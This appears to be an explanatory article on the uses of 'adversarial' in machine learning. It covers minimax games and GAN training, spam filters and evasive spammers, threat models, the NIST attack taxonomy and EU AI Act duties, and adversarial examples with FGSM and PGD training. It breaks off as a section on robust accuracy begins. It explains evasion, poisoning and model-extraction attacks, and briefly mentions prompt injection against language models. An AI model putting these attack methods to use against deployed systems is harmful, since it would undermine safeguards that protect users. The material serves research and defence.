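# The several meanings of "adversarial" in machine learning: adversarial training, generative adversarial networks and adversarial games

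## What it means to train a model against an opponent

In machine learning, "adversarial" describes methods and situations in which one party tries to raise a quantity that another tries to lower. The adversary is a person or program whose objective conflicts with that of the model in training or in use. The term covers hostile attacks on a model, such as a spammer's attempts to get messages past a filter, and training a model on simulated attacks so that real ones do less damage. It is part of the name of generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of neural networks in which one makes imitation data and the other estimates whether a sample is real. People also use it for agents that learn a game by playing opponents.

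These cases share most of their mathematics but little else. A spammer who gets past a filter wastes somebody's time or money, whereas a GAN's designer wants the generator to fool the discriminator. Because the mathematics is shared, this section starts with it, first for a model that has no opponent.

### One cost, then two

Training usually adjusts one set of parameters, the numbers inside a model that determine its output, to lower one loss. The loss measures how badly the model does on its training data. The standard method, gradient descent, finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest (the gradient), takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. If a model has a single parameter x and its loss is x², the slope at x is 2x, so with a step size of 0.1 each step replaces x with x − 0.1 · 2x = 0.8x. Starting from 1, x moves to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, and after 100 steps it is about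 two ten-billionths. Real losses depend on millions or billions of parameters and vary much less smoothly, but the steps still mostly lower the loss.

Training against an opponent adds a second player with parameters y and its own cost. Each player's cost depends on both x and y, but each player controls only one of them. In the lecture notes *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016), who introduced GANs with colleagues in 2014, gives this as the reason to treat the situation as a game. A step that lowers one player's cost may raise the other's, so "downhill" has no single meaning for the pair. Goodfellow's (2017) slides, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, describe traditional machine learning as looking for a minimum and adversarial machine learning as looking for an equilibrium.

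The simplest games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A single function f(x, y) then describes the whole game, where one player chooses x to make f small and the other chooses y to make it large. Many real contests are not zero-sum. A spammer, for example, spends time or money disguising each message, which is a loss to the spammer but no gain to the filter. But most of the theory starts from the zero-sum case, which a children's game can illustrate.

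### Matching pennies and von Neumann's theorem

Two people, Even and Odd, each lay down a penny. Even takes both coins if the faces match, and Odd takes both if they differ. Let f be Even's net winnings in pennies, which are either +1 or −1. Even wants f to be large, and Odd wants it to be small.

A best response is the choice that does best against a fixed choice by the other player. Odd's best response to heads is tails. Even's best response to tails is tails, to which Odd's best response is heads, and so on without end. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. This game has none if the players must choose heads or tails without randomizing. A player who sees the other's coin before choosing wins every time.

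A minimax problem expresses that order of play in symbols. In "min over x of max over y of f(x, y)", the x player commits first and the y player, having seen x, picks the y that makes f largest. The x player therefore picks the x that makes this largest value as small as possible. Swapping the min and the max makes the y player commit first. Going second never hurts, so the max-min value is never above the min-max value. In matching pennies without randomness, the gap between them is as wide as it can be, because Even's payoff is −1 if Even has to show first and +1 if Odd does.

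Suppose instead that the players randomise, with Even showing heads with probability p and Odd with probability q. Each can learn the other's probability but not which side the other will show next. Even's average winnings are then (2p − 1)(2q − 1) pennies a round. If Odd shows heads 60% of the time, Even's best response is always to show heads, which wins a fifth of a penny a round on average. If Odd shows heads exactly half the time, Even's average winnings are zero whatever Even does, and the same is true for Odd when Even shows heads half the time. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both players to show heads half the time, and it no longer matters who has to commit first.

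The mathematician John von Neumann extended this result from pennies to any game between two players with finitely many strategies each and gains that add up to zero. *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Games of Strategy"; von Neumann, 1928) proves that the max-min and min-max values of such a game are equal if the players may randomise. A strategy here is a complete plan for every situation that might come up, so a single choice by each player can stand for an entire game of chess. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001), a history of the result, quotes von Neumann's picture of two sides tugging the value of the game back and forth. For games with more players, he had a definition in 1928 but no proof that good strategies exist.

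Later mathematicians extended the theorem from lotteries over a finite list to continuous choices. The extension usually requires f to be convex in x and concave in y. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so a straight line between two points on its graph never falls below the graph. A concave function has the same shape upside down. If f meets this condition and the choices are suitably bounded, an equilibrium exists and fast algorithms find it.

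Neural networks break the condition on both sides. A network's loss is not convex in its weights, and when the adversary is also a network, its side of the problem is not concave. Goodfellow points out in his tutorial that the proof that the GAN game reaches its equilibrium assumes training can adjust each network's output directly, point by point. Actual training adjusts weights, and there the convexity that the proof needs is missing. Randomising doesn't help much in practice either. A computer stores weights to finite precision, so the number of possible networks is finite and von Neumann's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. But that equilibrium is a random choice among an astronomical number of networks, and training normally produces only one.

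Without convexity, even simple functions can lack an equilibrium. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, use f(x, y) = (x − y)², with both numbers between 0 and 1. The x player lowers f by moving closer to y, and the y player raises it by moving away from x. If x has to commit first, its best choice is the middle, y then chooses either end, and f is 1/4. If y has to commit first, x chooses the same position and f is 0. At every pair of positions, at least one player would do better by moving. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give sin(x + y), a smooth version of matching pennies without randomization, in which whoever moves second can always shift the sum to a trough or a crest.

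Jin and colleagues conclude that the Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for most uses in machine learning, because the players move in order. A designer picks a classifier, and the attacker then chooses noise to suit it. The sensible aim for whoever goes first is the x with the lowest worst case, whether or not the resulting pair is an equilibrium. Such an x always exists if f is continuous and the sets of choices are bounded and include their limits. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every instance. Still, the change of target seems right for security, where an attacker can usually study a system after its owner releases it.

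### Two players who circle

Gradient steps may fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. The standard demonstration is the game f(x, y) = xy, an exercise in Goodfellow's tutorial. This is matching pennies again, since Even's average winnings are xy when x = 2q − 1 and y = 2p − 1. If x and y can take any value, the equilibrium is at (0, 0). The function is linear in each variable separately, so it is convex in x and concave in y, and none of the problems with neural networks apply.

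The slope of xy in the x direction is y, and in the y direction it is x. Let x descend and y ascend at the same time, with a step size of 0.1:

- new x = x − 0.1y
- new y = y + 0.1x

From (1, 0) the pair moves to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), then to (0.97, 0.299). While x is positive, y grows. A positive y lowers x until x is negative, a negative x then lowers y until y is negative too, and a negative y raises x again. The pair makes about a quarter turn around the equilibrium in 16 steps and about a full turn in 63.

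The point (x, y) spirals outward instead of returning to where it started. After each step, its squared distance from the equilibrium is (x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)². The cross terms, −0.2xy and +0.2xy, cancel, leaving 1.01(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the distance by √1.01. From a starting distance of 1, the point is about 1.37 away after one full turn, 1.64 after 100 steps, and 145 after 1,000 steps. With the same step size, the one-player loss x² fell almost to zero in 100 steps.

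Smaller steps only slow the spiral. In the limit of infinitely small steps, Goodfellow's solution is a circle, and the players orbit forever at their starting distance from the equilibrium at its centre, even though each always moves in the direction that improves its own result.

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) analyses how several small changes to the rule affect this game. If the players take turns, so that y reacts to x's new position, the spiral stops growing but the pair still does not settle. The running average of its positions does converge to the solution, (0, 0). Averaging does not help when the players move simultaneously, because the average spirals away too. In another remedy, extrapolation, each player calculates the slope one step ahead and applies it from the present position. With a step size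 of 0.1, this multiplies the squared distance from (0, 0) by 0.9901 a step, so after 100 steps the pair is about 0.61 away, compared with 1.64 under simultaneous updates. Extrapolation needs two gradient calculations for every update, but the paper also gives a version that reuses an old gradient and needs only one. On a benchmark of small photographs, techniques of this family improved two common measures of GAN image quality by 4–6% over an earlier system, a useful gain but a much smaller one than the toy game might suggest.

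For games without the convex-concave structure, no improvement to the update rule can guarantee a quick solution in every case. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves this even for the weak goal of finding an approximately stationary point, where the slope of f predicts that neither player can improve by more than some small ε by moving in any direction. In the worst case, the number of times an algorithm must look up the value and slope of f grows exponentially with the number of dimensions or with 1/ε, even if the algorithm can compute without limit between look-ups. In ordinary minimisation, on the order of 1/ε² look-ups are enough to find the corresponding kind of point.

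Daskalakis and colleagues proved a similar bound in 2020, but only for games in which one player's choice restricts the other's. The more natural case, in which each player chooses independently, stayed open until the 2026 proof. The difficulty comes from the surface being rough for both the model and its opponent. If the model's side (x) is rough but the opponent's side (y) is still a dome, polynomially many look-ups are enough.

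This result should probably worry people who train networks less than the word "exponentially" suggests. The proof encodes a hard puzzle in a specially built function, and the game between two image networks may be nothing like it. People do train GANs successfully, but Daskalakis and colleagues describe practitioners' common experience of training as unstable, oscillating or divergent. Goodfellow wrote in 2016 that there was no theoretical argument that GAN games should converge and none that they should not. In adversarial machine learning, then, a long training run is weak evidence that the training has converged, and each method needs its own argument for why it works.

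### Contrived conflict and real conflict

Everything so far treats the two players alike. The formula xy is the same whether y stands for a second network on the same computer or a criminal in another country, but for most practical purposes the first thing to find out is which one it is.

Goodfellow distinguished contrived conflicts from real ones in ACM's *Adversarial Machine Learning with Ian Goodfellow*. In a contrived conflict, the designer sets up a competition between models because it has a useful side effect. In a GAN, for example, competition between two networks trains one of them to produce realistic data. A real conflict, such as the one between spammers and spam detectors, already exists, and the designer's model has to cope with it. The 2017 slides list board games, GANs and spam detection as three situations in which machine learning involves an adversary.

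Board games can involve both contrived and real conflict. When a program practises against a copy of itself, the conflict is contrived, but when it plays a human champion, the conflict is real, though harmless. Training a model against simulated attacks also mixes the two, with more at stake. The designer writes the attacker, so the conflict is contrived, but its purpose is to prepare the model for attackers whom the designer does not control. How well this training works depends on how closely the simulated attacker resembles the real ones, which can't be measured from within the game.

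Control over the opponent also matters for the mathematics. In a contrived conflict, the designer can decide who moves first, average the results or stop training when the model is performing well. GAN designers routinely change the imitator's loss function so that it learns faster when it is losing. The designer of a spam filter cannot do this for a spammer and would not want to. Goodfellow's tutorial suggests that the judging network in a GAN can be seen as a teacher, because it passes on to the imitator everything it has learned about the difference between real and fake. Remedies for the circling game like those of Gidel and colleagues need both players to follow the designer's rule, but in a real conflict only one of them does.

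The different uses of the word also have separate histories. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. The program learned partly by playing against another version of itself. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted a program that would explore its surroundings without a teacher. As Schmidhuber (2019) recounts in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, one network learned to predict the effects of another's actions, and the acting network was rewarded for the predictor's mistakes. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, applied the idea to defending against spam, describing filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters messages to fool it.

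Jin and colleagues use "adversarial training" to mean making a classifier robust to noise designed to mislead it, while Gidel and colleagues use it to mean training GANs. The narrower meaning, training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, is more useful because GAN training already has a name.

### Four questions about any adversary

Neither the word "adversarial" nor the formula is enough to identify the kind of conflict, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each use.

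- Who sets the adversary's goal? In a GAN the designer writes it down and can rewrite it tomorrow. A spammer's goal is the spammer's own, and the defender has to guess at it.
- What may the adversary do? An opponent at checkers has the legal moves and nothing more. In security, the corresponding statement is a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, knows and is able to change. A model that holds up under one threat model may fail at once under another, so a claim of robustness means little until somebody has said which attacks it covers.
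- What does the designer keep when training ends? With a GAN it is usually the imitator, which is to say one of the two opponents. After training against simulated attacks it is the model that was under attack, and the attacks have done their work. A program that learned by playing itself was on both sides all along.
- Who is harmed if the adversary wins? When spam gets through, the owner of the mailbox pays for it. When a GAN's imitator fools its judge, nobody inside the game has lost anything that matters, though people outside it may, if someone later uses the pictures to deceive them.

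## Spam filters and the people who try to get past them

In spam filtering, the adversaries are the people who send unwanted advertisements. They were doing this before anyone trained a model to catch spam, and the filters exist because of them.

Most machine learning methods assume that the learner's actions do not affect the data. Dalvi and colleagues, who described spam filtering as a game in 2004, started from the fact that spam breaks this assumption. Early filters worked well until spammers began adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. When the filters' makers caught up with those tricks, spammers found new ones. Methods that help a model follow gradual changes in its data are not enough here, because spammers change their messages in response to the filter.

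### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues studied naive Bayes, then the standard kind of spam filter. It scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The score is positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is too high. The method is "naive" because it treats every word as a separate piece of evidence, although words in real sentences depend on each other.

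The two players have separate gains and losses. The filter's owner gains from each correct decision and loses from each mistake, and blocking a real message is a far worse mistake than letting spam in. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with each change to it, if only because a heavily altered advertisement sells less.

Suppose a spam message scores +2.0 and the filter blocks anything that scores 0 or more. The spammer can add innocent words, each of which lowers the score by 0.4 and costs the spammer 1. Five words bring the score to exactly 0, which is still blocked, so the spammer needs a sixth. If a delivered message is worth 20 to the spammer, the value Dalvi and colleagues used in their experiments, adding six words leaves a profit of 14. Adding 19 words would still leave a profit of 1, and would get a message that started at +7.5 past the filter.

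If all words take the same effort to change and have the same effect, the spammer can find the easiest disguise by simple counting. If they differ, the spammer faces a version of the knapsack problem, which means choosing items that reach a target with the least total effort. This is NP-hard, but in practice a standard method solves it quickly once the scores are rounded. In the experiments, the simulated spammer needed less than 5 milliseconds per message in the simplest scenario and about half a second in the slowest.

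### The filter's reply

The owner's crudest response is to lower the score at which the filter blocks mail. To make the disguise in the example unprofitable, the owner would have to block everything that scores −5.6 or more, so that the spammer needs to add 20 words to get through. A lot of legitimate mail probably scores between −5.6 and 0, and the filter would block all of it.

Dalvi and colleagues proposed a more selective filter. A spammer who wants to add as few words as possible stops as soon as the message can get through. Disguised spam therefore collects just below the score at which the filter blocks a message, and it contains the words that lower the score most for the least effort. For each incoming message, the filter estimates the total probability of all the spam messages for which this one would be the easiest disguise. It compares that with the probability that the message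 is legitimate, and weighs the two possible mistakes by the harm each would do.

Suppose 203 of a week's messages score −0.4 and contain the spammer's six favourite words, and that 200 of them are spam and 3 are real. As in the experiments, a correct decision earns 1 point, a missed spam message loses 1, and a blocked real message loses 10, 100 or 1,000. Blocking the whole group instead of letting it through gains 2 points for each spam message, or 400 in total. With a penalty of 10, it loses 11 points for each real message, or 33 in total, so blocking is clearly worthwhile. With a penalty of 100, the loss is 303 and blocking is still just worthwhile. With a penalty of 1,000, the loss is 3,003, so the filter should let all 203 messages through.

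Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The figures below are for a penalty of 10.

| What the simulated spammer did | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | – |
| Added up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaced up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

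In the word-adding test, the adversary-aware filter blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. The simulated spammer disguised nearly all its spam, so a message that looked like plain spam was now more likely to be legitimate.

These results overstate how well the defence works, because the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the filter's designers expected. Each player knew the other's costs. The spammer also knew every score in the filter but assumed that the filter's owner was not responding. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied attackers who first have to find out how a filter works. They gave efficient methods for finding this out when the filter adds up scores, as naive Bayes does. Keeping the scores secret therefore protects such a filter less than its owner might hope.

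### Why the exchange need not settle

Spammers can adapt each time a filter is retrained. Suppose a spammer gets messages through by adding six words that are common in legitimate mail, set A, to lower their spam scores. When the filter's owner retrains it on recent mail, the set A words appear in so much spam that they no longer lower a message's score, so the spammer switches to six others, set B. Only legitimate senders now use the set A words, so the next retraining makes set A effective again and set B ineffective, and the spammer goes back to set A.

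Dalvi and colleagues found this pattern when they let their two players continue for many rounds. The players never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average result alternated between two values. As in the game xy, both sides keep changing their strategies because each responds sensibly to the other.

An equilibrium may still exist. A theorem by Dalvi and colleagues guarantees one if every change from one message to another either carries the same fixed penalty for the spammer or is impossible. But finding it requires knowing the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side does.

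The adversary-aware filter still did much better than the ordinary one in every round. But *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) notes that filters tend to lose accuracy as spammers change tactics, and that labelling new messages for retraining is expensive. It proposes a group of classifiers that can detect when their performance may be slipping and then retrain themselves. On real data from blogs, this greatly reduced the number of retrainings but did not eliminate the need for them.

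### What the attacker is free to change

The filter's results depended on its threat model, meaning what its designers assumed about the spammer's aims, knowledge and options. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) set out what a threat model should specify for attacks on a trained system.

Attackers differ in their goals. Some need a particular error, such as a camera system misidentifying them as a certain employee, while a spammer can use any error that delivers the message. Attackers also differ in what they know. A "white-box" attacker knows the model's internals and training data, while a "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The order of moves also matters, because a defender who goes second can collect the attacker's inputs and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues focus mostly on what the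 attacker may submit, and they distinguish five degrees of freedom.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: a given input, with changes that nobody could notice | They found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation: a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
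| Non-suspicious input: anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that has to pass both a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Content-constrained input: anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Spam is content-constrained, which means that the message has to keep its advertisement. The spammer can write the rest from scratch and doesn't mind if the recipient notices that it is padding.

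Most research on defences had assumed something much closer to the first row. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers with roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, usually an image, and may alter it only within a small fixed limit. Many of these papers were presented as contributions to security, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product that somebody would want to attack under those rules.

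A common illustration was a stop sign with changes so slight that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker who wants a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones. They add that an attacker may not need to alter anything, and can instead keep submitting ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many of the proposed defences made this easier by increasing the classifier's errors on ordinary images.

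Gilmer and colleagues also tested their argument on a classifier of handwritten digits. It had the best available defence against small changes, and nobody had broken that defence within the limits it was designed for. When they altered only the background of each image, leaving the digit easy to read, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, drawing a line across the image at a random angle, used no information about the model and typically succeeded within about six tries.

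Later reports of real attacks mostly support them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal from visitors. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the calculated changes common in research papers. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, an identity verification service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

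One reply is that much of the research on tiny changes has aims other than security. It grew out of the discovery that changes invisible to a person can make an image classifier fail. This failure is worth explaining even if no criminal would ever exploit it, because it shows that the classifier does not process images as people do. Small changes are also convenient for testing. A slightly altered picture of a cat can keep the label "cat", so researchers can test a model on new images without asking anyone to label them.

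Gilmer and colleagues accept such reasons and ask researchers to state them instead of claiming a security benefit. Goodfellow, one of the five authors, partly disagrees and argues separately in the same paper that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. A small, calculated change can be dangerous in all these ways even if such inputs almost never occur by chance.

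The critique seems right about most of the security claims, since protection against tiny changes is valuable only if attackers are limited to them or prefer them. The work's value as basic research doesn't depend on such attackers. Goodfellow hoped that solving this simplified problem would help with harder ones, but by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to work against other kinds of attack.

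### Evasion, poisoning and model extraction

Evasion attacks change the input to a finished model. In their NIST taxonomy, whose latest edition dates from March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues count the disguised spam that Dalvi and colleagues studied among the earliest known cases. That study came about nine years before researchers coined the term "adversarial example". The taxonomy also covers attacks on the training process and attempts to extract information from a model.

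A poisoning attack interferes with a model's training, for example by planting misleading data. In 2008 researchers showed how to poison a spam filter with messages full of words from legitimate mail. When the filter's owner labels these messages as spam and retrains on them, the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and starts blocking real mail, until it is useless. The attack is possible because a filter needs regular retraining to keep up with spammers. Some artists now use poisoning to defend themselves against companies that train image generators on their work.

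In model extraction, the attacker sends queries to a model to learn about its structure or parameters, which can make evasion easier. Lowd and Meek's spammers had a similar task. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a substitute model, studying it and applying what they had learned to the real system.

The taxonomy also covers language models. Its main additions there include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. Its advice is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that little of it rests on proof. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for the machine-learning methods in wide use, and many defences are used simply because they appear to work.

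NIST uses "adversarial machine learning" only for attacks and defences, whereas Goodfellow's 2017 slides also included GANs and board games. NIST's glossary defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample" that causes a model to make a mistake. Taken literally, that definition excludes a spam message written from scratch to beat a filter. Gilmer and colleagues' definition includes such a message, because it requires only that an attacker designed the input to cause a mistake.

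### Attacks and tests in EU law

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, uses the broader meaning of "adversarial examples". Its Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The text, published by the European Commission as *Article 15*, requires protection, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, attacks on confidentiality and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls "adversarial examples" or "model evasion".

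A separate paragraph of Article 15 requires resilience to errors and faults that involve no attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly separates adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns ordinary differences between the training data and the data a model later receives.

Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The first high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them just beforehand. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. The draft cybersecurity standard *prEN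 18282* (iTeh Standards) repeats Article 15's list of attacks almost word for word.

In Article 55, "adversarial" describes tests that companies must run on their own models. The article covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities or reach could cause harm on a large scale. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the providers of these models must evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the 2026 amendments did not suspend the duty. As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require the makers of high-risk systems to ensure that those systems withstand attacks by others.

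In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, a company's staff or outsiders working for it act as attackers. They look for inputs that make the model fail and report them so that the company can fix the faults. Companies increasingly use other models to do part of this work. Testers may use the same methods as real attackers, so lawmakers sometimes have to allow for such testing. For example, the 2026 amendments ban AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material, but their recitals allow for legitimate red-teaming to check that a system complies, where national law permits it.

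## Image classifiers trained on the worst small changes to their inputs

An image classifier takes the brightness values that make up a picture and outputs a label, such as "dog" or "ship". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a change too small to see often alters the label. Researchers had generally assumed that it would not, and by about 2013 neural networks matched people on several image benchmarks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues started from pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. For every picture they tried, in every network they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. Changes averaging less than 1% of the brightness range made AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich".

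They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Random changes do far less damage than calculated ones. In a test on handwritten digits, calculated changes made the classifiers get every answer wrong. Random noise roughly sixteen times as large still left about half of the answers right, even though people could hardly read the digits.

Many adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, including networks trained on different pictures. Among six networks that classified digits, between 2% and 87% of the examples made for one network fooled another, depending on the pair. Even a modest rate matters for security, because attackers can make examples using their own network and then try them on somebody else's.

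### How tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues thought that adversarial examples lay in "pockets" that ordinary pictures hardly ever reach. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause, which applies even to a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and picks a label according to whether the score is above or below zero.

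A colour picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. Suppose a linear classifier gives every input a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each input by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. Changing one input moves the score by at most about 0.0003. But an attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that all 3,072 push the score the same way, moving it by about 0.96. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.017 (one standard deviation).

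The calculated change is therefore about 55 times as effective as noise of the same size. That ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is greater for larger pictures. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and with the same weights the attacker could move the score by 47, against about 0.12 for noise. The much smaller effect of noise explains why nobody had found the problem by adding noise to pictures.

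Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for small changes to fool them, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. Their main evidence was that an attack based on this assumption worked on many kinds of network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported evidence against this explanation. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at kinks, and the paper found that a picture and its adversarial version usually fall on different pieces. The network was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

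*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes another explanation, in which classifiers rely on features that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. This would explain transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures would learn the same fragile features. The way many small changes add up still seems to best explain why each change can be so small, while the fragile features may be what the changes act on.

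### The largest loss within a permitted set

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's goal as a minimax problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The attacker may change the picture by any δ in the set S. The inner part of the formula finds the permitted change with the largest loss for each picture. The outer part averages these losses over all pictures and looks for the weights that make the average as small as possible. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only "no change".

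The set S of allowed changes fully defines the threat model. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change all 3,072 values in an image, each by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The size of the largest change to any single value is called the L∞ norm, and the set of all changes within a limit on that norm is called a norm ball. If the loss is small for every change in the ball, no permitted attack can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The formula is therefore a more ambitious goal than resisting a list of known attacks. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses a search to approximate it.

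### One training step

Each step of adversarial training begins with an attack on the current network. The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with each weight. FGSM uses the same calculation to find how the loss changes with each input, keeps only the sign, and moves every input by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss:

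altered picture = x + ε · sign(slope of L with respect to x)

where ε is the limit, for example 8/255. For the linear classifier above, this is exactly the worst change. For a deep network it is a guess based on the slope at one point.

With the change to each pixel limited to a quarter of the brightness range, this guess at the worst alteration raised a network's error on handwritten digits from about 1% to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained on an equal mix of ordinary and altered digits, recomputing the alterations as the weights changed. The error on attacked digits fell to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. In a larger network, adversarial training also lowered the error on unaltered digits, from 1.14% to about 0.78%.

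Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method Mądry and colleagues used, replaces FGSM's single large move with several small ones. Suppose one colour value is 100 and the attacker may set it anywhere from 92 to 108. FGSM jumps straight to 92 or 108. PGD starts at a random point in the range, say 103, computes the slopes there and moves the value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, to 105. It recomputes the slopes before each further move. Two more moves in the same direction give 107 and then 109, which is outside the range, so PGD sets the value to 108. All 3,072 values move at once, so the best direction for any one of them may reverse along the way. PGD can respond by changing direction, but FGSM cannot because it moves only once. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven moves per picture.

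The step ends with ordinary training on the altered picture, which keeps the original's label. Danskin's theorem justifies this, even though the worst change for the new weights may differ from the one found for the old weights. By the theorem, we can find how the worst-case loss responds to a small change in the weights by holding the worst input fixed and taking the slope of the loss with respect to the weights.

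For example, suppose the loss is θδ − δ²/2, where the defender chooses θ and the attacker chooses δ. When θ is 3, the attacker's best choice is δ = 3, and the loss is 4.5. If the defender lowers θ to 2.9 and the attacker keeps δ at 3, the loss falls to 4.2. If the attacker switches to its new best choice, δ = 2.9, the loss is 4.205. The switch adds only 0.005 because the loss changes very little with δ near its maximum.

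Strictly, the theorem does not apply to these networks because their loss is not differentiable everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. But Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily throughout training.

This procedure also avoids the circling described earlier for the game xy, in which each player took one small step at a time. Suppose instead that the player choosing y can pick any value from −1 to 1 and finds the best reply before each step by the player choosing x. The worst case for x is then its distance from zero, and steps of 0.1 bring x from 1 to 0 in ten moves. Adversarial training gains some of the same stability because the attacker searches properly before the defender moves.

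Searching with ten moves per picture, now a common choice, makes a training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. One-step training takes less computation but can fail abruptly. Mądry and colleagues found that, when the limit was large, networks trained on FGSM attacks learned to handle those attacks but had no resistance to PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest fast method still collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network reached about 50% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures.

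### From 46% to 75% in seven years

Researchers evaluate a robust classifier by its clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered pictures it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures it classifies correctly under a specified attack.

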